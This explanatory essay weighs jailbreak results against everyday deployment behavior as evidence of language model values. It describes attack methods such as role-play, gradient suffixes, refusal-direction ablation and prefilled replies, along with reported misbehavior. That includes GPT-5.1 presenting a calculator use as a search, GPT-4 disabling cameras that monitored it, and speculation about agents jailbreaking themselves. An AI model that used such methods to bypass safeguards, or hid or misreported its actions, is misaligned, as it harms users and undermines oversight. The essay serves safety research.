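# Worst-case attacks versus typical behavior as evidence about language model values

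## What do attacks and everyday use each measure?

A language model is a program that continues text, and developers build one in two stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. For GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists material from the public internet, data from partner companies, and text that users, trainers and researchers provided. After this stage, a model writes fluently, but it follows instructions poorly and reproduces the nastier parts of the internet. In the second stage, safety training, people write or rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers those people prefer, until it helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones, such as a request for help making a nerve agent.

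A jailbreak, or attack, is an input crafted to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Testers have found jailbreaks for nearly every model they have seriously examined. In most everyday use, though, people ask for things like code, recipes and letters, and the model helps without doing anything alarming. Both facts seem to be evidence about the model's values, meaning its stable dispositions to favor some outcomes or actions across many situations. (The word implies nothing about consciousness.) Researchers disagree about which fact is better evidence.

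### How attacks work

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism, including impersonation, persuasion and disguised encodings. Five broader types are enough for the dispute over values.

In a role-play attack, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules. This character is a persona that replaces the model's default persona, the polite assistant that safety training produces. A false story keeps the assistant persona but gives it a reason to help. In some early attacks on ChatGPT, for example, users claimed to be researchers who needed examples of what a model should never write. Other attacks begin with a harmless conversation and escalate over many turns. Attackers can also use a program that tries many variations of a string, keeps those that make a harmful answer more likely, and often ends with text that looks like gibberish.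 Some attackers simply send the same request repeatedly, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may comply after dozens of refusals.

### The average and the maximum

Because of that last type, asking whether an input breaks the model is too crude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead uses the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that one sampled response to an input x shows a particular bad behavior, such as giving usable instructions for making a poison. A tester estimates p(x) by sending x many times and counting how often the behavior appears. The paper reports that many inputs, including jailbreaks that appear to have failed, have small but nonzero values of p(x). Small values matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. At p(x) = 0.01, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of at least one success.

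Typical behavior is the average of p(x) over the requests people send, and worst-case behavior is its maximum over the inputs an attacker may choose.

Suppose a model receives a million requests. For 999,999 of them, the probability of a bad response, p(x), is 10⁻⁹. The remaining one is a good jailbreak, with p(x) = 0.9. The probabilities sum to about 0.901, so the average is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, while the maximum is 0.9. A report on this model could accurately say either that it gives a bad response less than once per million requests or that it gives in to a jailbreak nine times out of ten.

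Two variations on this traffic help show what each number measures. The last column gives the chance that at least one of the million responses is bad, which is one minus the product of all the (1 − p(x)). Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk.

| One million requests | Average p(x) | Largest p(x) | Chance of at least one bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999,999 ordinary requests and one attack | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 | 90% |
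| Ordinary requests only | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% |
| Every request equally risky, at 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 59% |

If the one attacker leaves, the average falls about 900-fold even though the model hasn't changed. The average therefore describes the model together with its users, and it can improve or worsen when only the users change. The first and last cases have the same average, but in one almost all the danger comes from the tail, the rare inputs where bad behavior concentrates, and the other has no tail. Someone who saw only the average could not tell a model with one severe weakness from a model that is slightly and evenly unreliable, and those seem like quite different findings about its values.

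### Measuring typical behavior

Developers have only recently begun to measure typical behavior well. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that most safety tests are poor evidence of how often a model will behave badly in use, because they cover too little, use unrepresentative prompts, and usually look like tests to the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes their alternative, in which the developer takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply from each, has the new model write its own, and counts the bad ones. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations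 and nearly all of the conventional test material.

However, OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The model in the worked example, with 0.9 failures per million, fails at less than a fifth of that rate, so a replay of this size could easily find no failures. OpenAI therefore presents replay as a complement to adversarial testing and uses both.

### Searching for the worst case

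Nobody can try every input, so a tester learns only the largest p(x) found so far, and the true maximum may be higher.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first drew the distinction on which the present debate rests. They call a model aligned if it is helpful and harmless with ordinary users, and adversarially aligned if it stays that way even when someone constructs the worst possible input. They borrowed the idea from research on image classifiers, where tiny deliberate changes to a picture can produce any label the attacker chooses. They said they had no particular attacker in mind. Engineers may study how a self-driving car copes with the worst possible situation even if they doubt that anyone would try to make it crash, and adversarial inputs can likewise be used to study a language model's worst-case behavior.

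Researchers ran two automated text attacks against three small models, letting each attack alter up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counting a success when the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. The stronger attack worked up to 61% of the time on LLaMA, a chat model without safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version with it. Either safety training had made Vicuna robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers tested the attacks on puzzles known to have a solution. They used brute force to find inputs that made an older model, GPT-2, produce a very unlikely word, then had the attacks search for any input that did the same. The stronger attack solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could alter ten times as many tokens. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure against a model is little evidence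 that it has no weak points.

The researchers then attacked models that accept images. Pixel values vary smoothly, so a program can calculate which small changes to an image make the model more likely to begin its reply harmfully. Once a reply began that way, the model tended to continue harmfully. The attack worked every time on all four models they tried. They concluded that such models may usually be harmless but not remain so under attack, and they conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed. That conjecture has held up, and automated text attacks are now routine.

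Since testers can't reach the maximum, they now often report how much time or money it takes to find a bad enough input. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had examined. For two systems released six months apart, the expert time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the measured maximum had barely changed, while the time needed to reach it had risen about fortyfold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that $58 was enough to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, several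 hundred thousand prompts produced no universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for whole products, which include more than the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals as one layer and separate classifiers that screen conversations as another. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. The FAR.AI and OpenAI test sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but a good part of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance seems to have come from outside the model. A classifier that blocks an answer protects the public as well as a refusal does, but the block isn't evidence about the model's values.

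### Four questions in one

"Which fact matters more?" has no single answer, because people who argue about jailbreaks are often asking different things.

Neither number settles whether the model has values at all. A model could get a very low average by recognizing the surface features of harmful requests, without having any disposition against harm, and a real disposition could still give way under some input. People also disagree about what the values would belong to. In the discussion of *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that only personas have values, and that asking whether the underlying model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The reply was that safety depends on the model as a whole, so the assistant persona must also be hard to dislodge.

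A model's values, if it has any, may be shallow, meaning they are dispositions that hold only on inputs resembling the training examples. Detecting shallow values requires knowing how p(x) changes as inputs become less familiar, and a single average or maximum gives very little information about this. Attacks are one way to produce inputs unlike the training examples, but an unusual language or a strange task might also work.

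A model's average behavior in traffic that excludes attackers shows whether it fails when no one is trying to make it fail. For example, while replaying conversations, OpenAI found GPT-5.1 using a browser tool as a calculator and presenting this to the user as a search. No user had tried to cause this.

Companies and governments have to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. That depends on how bad the worst outcome is, who has access, and what other protections surround the model. If one successful attack could help someone build a weapon, worst-case behavior deserves most of the attention, however good the model's average behavior is. A company could reasonably hold back a model with excellent values because a determined attacker can get around them, or release one with doubtful values inside heavy safeguards.

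### Misuse and misalignment

Much of the confusion comes from treating misuse and misalignment as the same kind of harm. Misuse is harm that a user wants and the model helps with, while misalignment is harm that comes from the model's own dispositions. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the safety report draws a similar line between malicious use, where someone intends the harm, and malfunctions, where the system itself fails.

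A successful jailbreak is direct evidence about misuse. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope stressed that the user is the one searching for a damaging input: "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself." The bad intent also comes from a person when a malicious third party, as Carlini and colleagues call it, hides instructions in an email that an honest user's assistant will read.

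A model can do badly on jailbreak tests and still behave well toward its users, or the reverse. A model that cares only about doing what its user asks would fail the tests, since it would help make a poison without any jailbreak, but it would never work against the person using it. A different model might pass by refusing every harmful request and resisting every attack, yet quietly falsify its results whenever a task proved too hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates the evidence in much this way. It puts jailbreak tests in its chapter on robustness, meaning how far good behavior survives inputs chosen to break it, and the replay of coding work by OpenAI's own staff in its chapter on alignment.

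Concluding from a jailbreak that a model is misaligned requires a further premise, usually that a refusal which gives way so easily must rest on shallow values. Optimists answer that attacks use unrepresentative inputs, so a model's behavior in ordinary use is a better guide to its values. One reply is that a billion users will enter some of these inputs without an attacker. In the optimists' favor, pressure or deceit can also make people act against values they really hold.

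## Do successful attacks show that a model's values are shallow?

The most direct recent case for answering yes is *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment*, the February 2026 post whose commenters argued over whether only personas have values. Inner misalignment is a failure in which training rewards the right behavior, but the model learns something else that merely coincides with it on the training examples. The post sets borderline requests aside and considers only flagrant ones, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe or for help hacking a hospital. Its argument has five steps:

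1. The rule "don't help people cause obvious serious harm" is simple and common in training text. Companies train it heavily, and they have strong commercial reasons to make it stick.
2. The training signal points the right way, since no rater marks a nerve agent recipe as a good answer.
3. The model knows that such a request is bad, even while it complies.
4. A change of wording, language or file format still gets it to comply.
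5. So the model never learned the rule. It learned a narrow stand-in that gives the same answers on inputs like the training examples.

The post treats this as evidence against alignment by default, the view that ordinary training on human text plus modest safety training yields broadly good values. If such training could instill any value, it should have instilled this one.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the model knows it is breaking a rule. If it doesn't know, a jailbreak looks like an error of perception, like those image classifiers make, and is little evidence of what the model would do once it understood the request. A footnote to the post addresses this objection, arguing that mere confusion doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

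### How heavily do developers train the rule?

The rule is simple to state, but developers can't train it in isolation. The same model has to help toxicologists, novelists and the people who defend hospital networks, so training has to teach it which requests the rule forbids as well as the rule itself. Restricting the argument to flagrant requests removes only some of this difficulty, because much of an attacker's skill lies in disguising flagrant requests as legitimate ones.

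Developers also train some parts of the rule much harder than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI (2025) reported that getting past safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributed the gap to companies' deliberate investment in a subset of topics. A general disposition against harm should produce more even resistance across subjects, so this thirtyfold gap looks more like a patchwork than a rule. But the comparison is confounded, because biological weapons are worse than most things people ask about, and companies may guard that subject with extra classifiers outside the model.

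Davies also compared resistance with scores on capability benchmarks and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This weak relationship is a difficulty for optimists who expect alignment to get easier as models improve, though they can reply that they never meant resistance to attack when they spoke of alignment.

### Deception, persona swaps and bypasses

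People who replied to the post described three quite different ways for an attack to succeed, and each has its own implications for values.

Some attacks work by deceiving the model. In a well-known early case, the user claimed to be grieving for a grandmother who used to recite the recipe for an incendiary weapon at bedtime. One commenter argued that if the story were true, answering might be kind and would do no harm, because the user would already know the recipe. On this reading, the model's moral judgment is sound but the model is gullible, as people sometimes are. The commenter also argued that a story that gives moral reasons can only work on a system that gives such reasons some weight, so the success of these attacks is evidence that the model has absorbed something like human morality.

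Another commenter was unconvinced, because they thought jailbreaks rarely work by planting a false belief, and we call a person unethical if they let someone talk them into murder while fully aware that it is wrong. Neither commenter had figures on how often real attacks rely on a story, although someone could count using existing collections of real jailbreaks. The commenter who defended the deception reading acknowledged that a carefully tuned jailbreak loses much of its effect when paraphrased, which is evidence against that reading. A paraphrase tells the same story, so the exact wording shouldn't matter much if the model were persuaded only by the story.

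Other attacks get the model to adopt a different persona. If only personas have values, then a role-play attack gets a different character to answer and leaves the assistant's values unchanged. The commenter who held this view applied it also to attacks that supply hundreds of invented examples of compliance, or that escalate over many turns, because both gradually pull the model out of its default character. (Long conversations can do this without any attacker.) Someone defending the post responded by splitting alignment by default into two predictions. The first is that developers can easily train a good assistant persona, and the second is that they can easily make it so dominant that no other persona appears in practice. Persona swaps are strong evidence against the second prediction, as the commenter conceded, but almost no evidence about whether the assistant persona is good.

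Other attacks use unreadable strings, which contain no story or character. One participant recalled that GPT-4, given a single letter repeated at great length, would behave like a raw text predictor and produce things it would otherwise decline to say. Such an input can't persuade anyone of anything. It disables whatever normally stops a harmful answer without changing the reasons for stopping.

The shallow-values argument depends on bypasses, but even a bypass can be interpreted in two ways. Refusal may be all there is to the model's harmlessness, in which case the attack shows how shallow that harmlessness was. Or refusal may be only one way the model expresses a broader disposition, which remains in place when the attack blocks refusal. The model's behavior under attack looks the same either way, which is a good reason to examine what happens inside the model.

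### Refusal as a direction

For each token it processes, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, that each layer updates. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that track a property they want to study.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found and erased a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for every layer and each token position after the instruction, and they kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation examples. To erase this direction, r, scaled to length one, they replaced every activation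 x with x − r(r·x), which removes the part of x that lies along r.

After the direction was erased, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Building the erasure permanently into a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5. Scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed, scores on a truthfulness test fell slightly, and the chat personality stayed the same in preliminary checks.

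An edit that removed a deep concern for other people would presumably change more than refusals, but the model's personality stayed the same. So either the model never had that concern, or it did and refusing was a separate, shallower habit.

Arditi and colleagues also tested an unreadable attack suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests three times: plain, with the attack suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random suffix, but the attack suffix reduced its activation to about the level seen with harmless requests. With the attack suffix, the model components that normally contribute most to that direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The attack bypassed refusal in an almost literal sense, though this result comes from one suffix on one model.

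"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" leaves open what the direction represents. It might represent refusal, or it might represent harm or danger, and the claim that the model knows a request is harmful depends on which. If the suffix suppressed the model's recognition of harm, the model complied because it missed the danger, but if the suffix suppressed only the tendency to refuse, the model complied despite recognizing the harm.

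Later work has found more than one direction that can control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of such directions in 2025. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds, including those for lack of ability or an unclear request, and found a distinct direction for each. Yet pushing a model along any of these 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more often, both when refusal was warranted and when it wasn't. This suggests that the directions have the act of declining in common, rather than a judgment about harm.

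### Does the model know that the request is harmful?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's representation of harm from its refusal. A model may stop refusing a harmful request if the researcher deletes the formatting tokens that follow the user's text, so refusal seemed to form at those tokens, after the model had read the request. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last formatting token, concentrating on requests the model had handled wrongly. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were close to those for other harmful requests. By the last formatting token, they were close to those for harmless requests that it accepted. The earlier activations seem to track harm, while the later ones track what the model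 is about to do.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rival explanation that the later position also tracks harm and the model had simply misjudged these cases. They gave the model a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only around 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

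On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some types of attack. A detector built on the harm signal caught 75% of persuasion attacks on the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model for detecting harmful content. A model deceived by a persuasion attack should show no harm signal, so this result counts against the view that the model has merely been fooled.

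How serious this problem is depends on what the harm direction represents. Researchers derive it by contrasting plainly harmful requests with innocuous ones, so it may indicate only that a request concerns something dangerous. Similarly, a pharmacist fooled by a forged prescription knows that the drug is dangerous but not that dispensing it is wrong. To show that a model complied while registering that compliance was wrong, an experiment would have to separate a dangerous request with a good excuse from the same request without one, and researchers didn't design the harm direction to make that distinction.

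*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports contrary evidence. Successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request in most models, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. However, the attacks that lowered it most, which used distracting material and poems, weren't the ones that succeeded most often, so a weaker harm signal can't fully explain why jailbreaks succeed.

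The disagreement seems to come partly from grouping different attacks together. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for three types of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B. They also built matching directions from the first 32 tokens of the replies to see what the model represented while writing.

| Attack | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Both signals while writing |
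|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting the request to sound acceptable | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Disguising the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The claim that the model knows a request is harmful is therefore false for two of the three attacks while the model is reading, but largely true once it starts to write. The persona attack best fits the idea of a bypass, since the model detects harm but the refusal doesn't follow. The code disguise looks more like a failure of recognition. In the rewriting attack, the refusal signal was active and the model complied anyway, so the harm and refusal signals can't be the full mechanism.

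Even the later recognition of harm may be weak. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that harm becomes easier to detect in the activations as a harmful answer gets longer. But the signal was clear only when researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. It was much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself. The information is available if something prompts the model to use it, but there may be no such prompt when it writes normally.

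### Why recognition doesn't stop the answer

If a model registers harm while writing a harmful answer, one would expect any real aversion to harm to make it stop. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to stop to safety training that mainly changes how replies begin. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe by learning a few opening words. The researchers also compared the word probabilities of models before and after safety training, and found that most of the change was in the first few tokens.

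The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let h be a harmful answer to a request x, and h₁ its first token. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

In the extreme case, training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, so the model never gives the answer when asked directly. The same model could still complete the answer every time an attacker supplies that token. Real models are less extreme. Given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and given 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

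Ordinary training has trouble correcting this. People who write sample answers don't write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then stop. And once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings that a rater could penalize. So developers do train the rule heavily, as the argument for inner misalignment claims, but mostly on the first words of a reply and very little on the rest. This kind of shallowness concerns position in a reply, so it isn't the same as having shallow values. The two are connected, though, because a half-written harmful answer is an input that the training examples leave out.

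Qi and colleagues repaired this weakness with a small amount of further training. They used 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal, mixed with ordinary tasks to preserve the model's usefulness. When the model was given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Success rates also fell for attacks that the new examples didn't contain, from 36.5% to 18.4% for an unreadable-suffix attack and from 54.9% to 11.3% for an attack that varies the settings for random word choice. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training material in stages had an effect deeper into the reply. Between positions 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe words rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. Chua and colleagues trained the harm and refusal signals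 to rise together, both while the model reads and while it writes, and cut average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 in each of their two main models.

The suffix attack's remaining 18.4% success rate is consistent with the new training having added only another narrow habit. But improvement on attacks absent from the examples is what we would expect if the training had connected refusal to something more general that the model already had. If 256 examples are enough to make a model break off a harmful answer, it probably already had the concept of harm.

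The connection is only partial, however. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that supply the start of a model's reply, and restored the harm signal during the attack. This brought refusals back 34 and 17 percentage points more often than a random change of the same size did. Replacing the model's entire internal state brought refusals back every time, but so did substituting the state from a benign prompt, so the effect came from disruption and had nothing to do with harm.

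Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, and in those models safety training does seem to have taught a narrow stand-in for refusing harm. This is weaker evidence about the models' values, because an aversion to harm would also appear in behaviors other than refusal. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of the largest commercial models, because outside researchers usually can't examine their activations.

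### Does mathematics guarantee that every model has a jailbreak?

One commenter on the post thought a theorem had proved years ago that jailbreaks exist for every model with any chance of misbehaving. If that were true, finding a jailbreak would reveal little about a particular model's values, because even a model with excellent values and a tiny chance of error would have jailbreaks.

The theorem comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They suppose that every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behavior, such as politeness, and they measure a model by the average score of the sentences it produces. They then assume that the model's probability distribution over text, P, is a mixture of two components:

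P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, which can be tiny but must be greater than zero. The result depends mainly on two further assumptions. First, the bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before. Second, the components must remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, however long it gets, each new sentence must on average add more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, that P₋ rather than P₊ produced it.

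Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than about

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The proof uses Bayes' rule. A sentence typical of the bad component shifts the odds toward that component by a factor of roughly e^β, and the model's next sentence follows the new odds. Since the odds start near α, about log(1/α)/β such sentences bring them level, and a few more let the bad component dominate.

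Making the bad component rarer therefore only slowly increases the number of sentences an attack needs. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 for some behaviors of Llama models, and β between 5 and 20. In the rarest case, α is e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 6.7, so seven sentences are enough. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, the model turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, as the theory predicted. The experiment used a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly in place of P₋, because no one can extract a model's true components.

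The theorem doesn't show that a prompt can make any possible output almost certain. Suppose that P₋ produces a rude sentence, scoring −1, 60% of the time and a polite one, scoring +1, the other 40%. The average score, γ, is then −0.2, and the theorem guarantees only that some prompt makes the model about that rude on average. The theorem also applies only if the bad sentence belongs to a component that stays bad after every prompt, so a small chance of a bad sentence isn't enough. Whether real models contain such components is an open question. The commenter first claimed that some prompt can push the probability of any possible behavior arbitrarily close to 1, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper.

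Another participant doubted that it matters much whether a breaking input exists. Cryptographic systems have one too, the correct password, and they are secure because it is too hard to find.

For the argument about values, the theorem is most relevant to persona swaps. Its misleading prompt is written in the voice of a badly behaved character, and the model continues in that voice. A model whose default persona had excellent values would still meet the theorem's assumptions if a trace of some persistently bad character survived from pretraining. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, which would make it easier to elicit. Neither result is evidence about whether the assistant's own values are shallow. Even if every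 model has a breaking input, models differ in how hard that input is to find.

### How hard are current models to break?

Successful attacks have become harder to find, and the claim that a change of wording is enough to defeat a model has quickly become outdated. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models voting on every apparent success. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, in which a program uses the model's responses to revise its next attempt.

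For these two models, that removes much of what made the original argument vivid, which was how little effort the tricks took. It doesn't show what the models learned instead. Developers may have taught them to recognize disguises in general, or may just have added the known disguises to the training examples. According to the February post, written before this result, success after years of trial and error would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

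Government testers with time and expertise still bypass models' safeguards. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

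Developers also report progress. OpenAI credits new training techniques for GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that the gain extends to long tasks. The company also trained Astra to refuse more readily when it has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. Which requests a model refuses therefore partly reflects company policy about whom to trust, though a cautious person might draw the line in the same way.

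Anthropic's evidence is harder to connect to values. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, and has drafted a scale for grading jailbreak severity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a dispute that showed the need for an agreed scale. When Fable 5 launched, an outsider announced a jailbreak, and the company replied that it wasn't a real one. Even a failed attack doesn't necessarily show that Fable 5 itself refused, because an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over when the classifiers around Fable 5 detect cyber use.

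## Why do optimists call attacks an unrepresentative sample?

Optimists rarely deny that attacks work, but they object to how attackers select inputs. An attacker discards every input on which the model behaves well and reports the one on which it doesn't, so a successful attack reveals little about how the model behaves the rest of the time. Hardly anyone disputes this. It is harder to say which inputs would make a fair sample, and the leading optimists give different answers.

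### Who is looking for the bad input?

For Quintin Pope, whose 2023 post supplied the line about ChatGPT not trying to jailbreak itself, what matters is who does the searching. Pope was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist who wants alignment researchers to think like computer security experts. Pope doubts that the comparison fits. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. But a training method that produced an AI with good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution, since nothing in the training process is plotting a way around the method. (The 99% here is a share of attempts to train a model, not a share of inputs.)

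Pope grants that attackers turn up once a company releases a model, but the model itself doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward the inputs that would break it. Pope therefore proposes testing a system's values by whether it moves toward such inputs or away from them. Pope argues that people can be broken too, and that decent people try to avoid situations that would break them.

The evidence that models pass this test is weak. Pope gave GPT-4 a hospital scenario in which it could turn off the cameras that exposed it to adversarial inputs. GPT-4 turned them off in about half the runs, excluding those in which it denied controlling the cameras, and it almost always proposed alerting the staff. But Pope had adjusted the scenario to get usable answers, and what a model writes about a story is not a reliable indication of what it would do.

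One commenter on the post accepted the test but doubted that future models would pass it. If a language model works for a long time as an agent with a persistent goal, safety training will rule out some of the most effective ways to reach that goal. Almost any goal would therefore give the agent a reason to jailbreak itself. Developers who patch the self-jailbreaking they notice also favor agents that hide it. GPT-4 said it disliked being jailbroken, but it had never had anything to gain from a jailbreak.

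This reply depends on models having persistent goals, and Pope's answer is to avoid creating hostile systems in the first place. But the claim that nothing in training searches for flaws is too strong. A commenter on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, pointed out that a model can jailbreak its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. This requires no human attacker, because training strengthens whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes. Pope partly concedes the point, advising developers not to reward bad actions but admitting that this is hard when nobody knows exactly what the scorer rewards.

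If a model searches for ways around its constraints, the attack results become relevant to misalignment as well as misuse, because they indicate how many gaps exist and how much effort it takes to find them. Pope's point seems right for a chatbot answering a single question, but it is less certain for an agent that works unsupervised for days.

### A model that anyone can steer

Pope's second argument is about control. When a developer trains a model never to insult people and a user writes a prompt that produces insults, Pope thinks both are steering the model, which usually follows whoever steered last. On this view, concluding that models are hard to control is like watching table tennis and concluding that the ball tends to reverse direction on its own. Pope and Nora Belrose put this more bluntly in their essay *AI is easy to control*, where they call jailbreaks a method of controlling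 AI.

Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's response to the essay, could not see how this helped. Another commenter explained that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so humans still control the model. But different humans can want opposite things. When a user gets past the developer's training, the developer loses control of the behavior that the training was meant to control.

Steerability also weakens the optimists' case that models have good values. If a model follows whoever steered it last, its decent everyday behavior mainly shows that the developer usually steered last. A model with good values would sometimes resist being steered. However, a jailbroken model typically does what its user asked for, which is evidence against the fear that the attack released some hidden goal of the model's own.

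### Which inputs does a safe model have to handle?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, argues that safety doesn't require AI systems to have good values. In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he accepts that their motives may turn out to be strange. He wants them to follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown. He calls an input dangerous if it gives a model such an opportunity. A safe model has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, and developers can limit which ones those are.

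This standard excludes most jailbreaks, which ask for harmful text and give the model no chance to escape control. It also excludes most everyday use. A request for a recipe gives a model no opportunity to go rogue, so even a million good recipes are little evidence that it would turn down such an opportunity. The relevant inputs are more like those an agent with wide access and little oversight would receive. Carlsmith's argument therefore weakens the case from attacks, but it doesn't support relying on ordinary conversation instead.

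Carlsmith also thinks that worried observers count evidence selectively. They treat an episode such as the 2023 misbehavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of such episodes as a sign that it is easier. Probability theory supports the complaint. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that a model's values are good or bad, and expects a public incident with probability 40% if they are bad and 10% if they are good. An incident should raise their belief in bad values from 50% to 80%. If nothing happens, it should fall to

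(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%.

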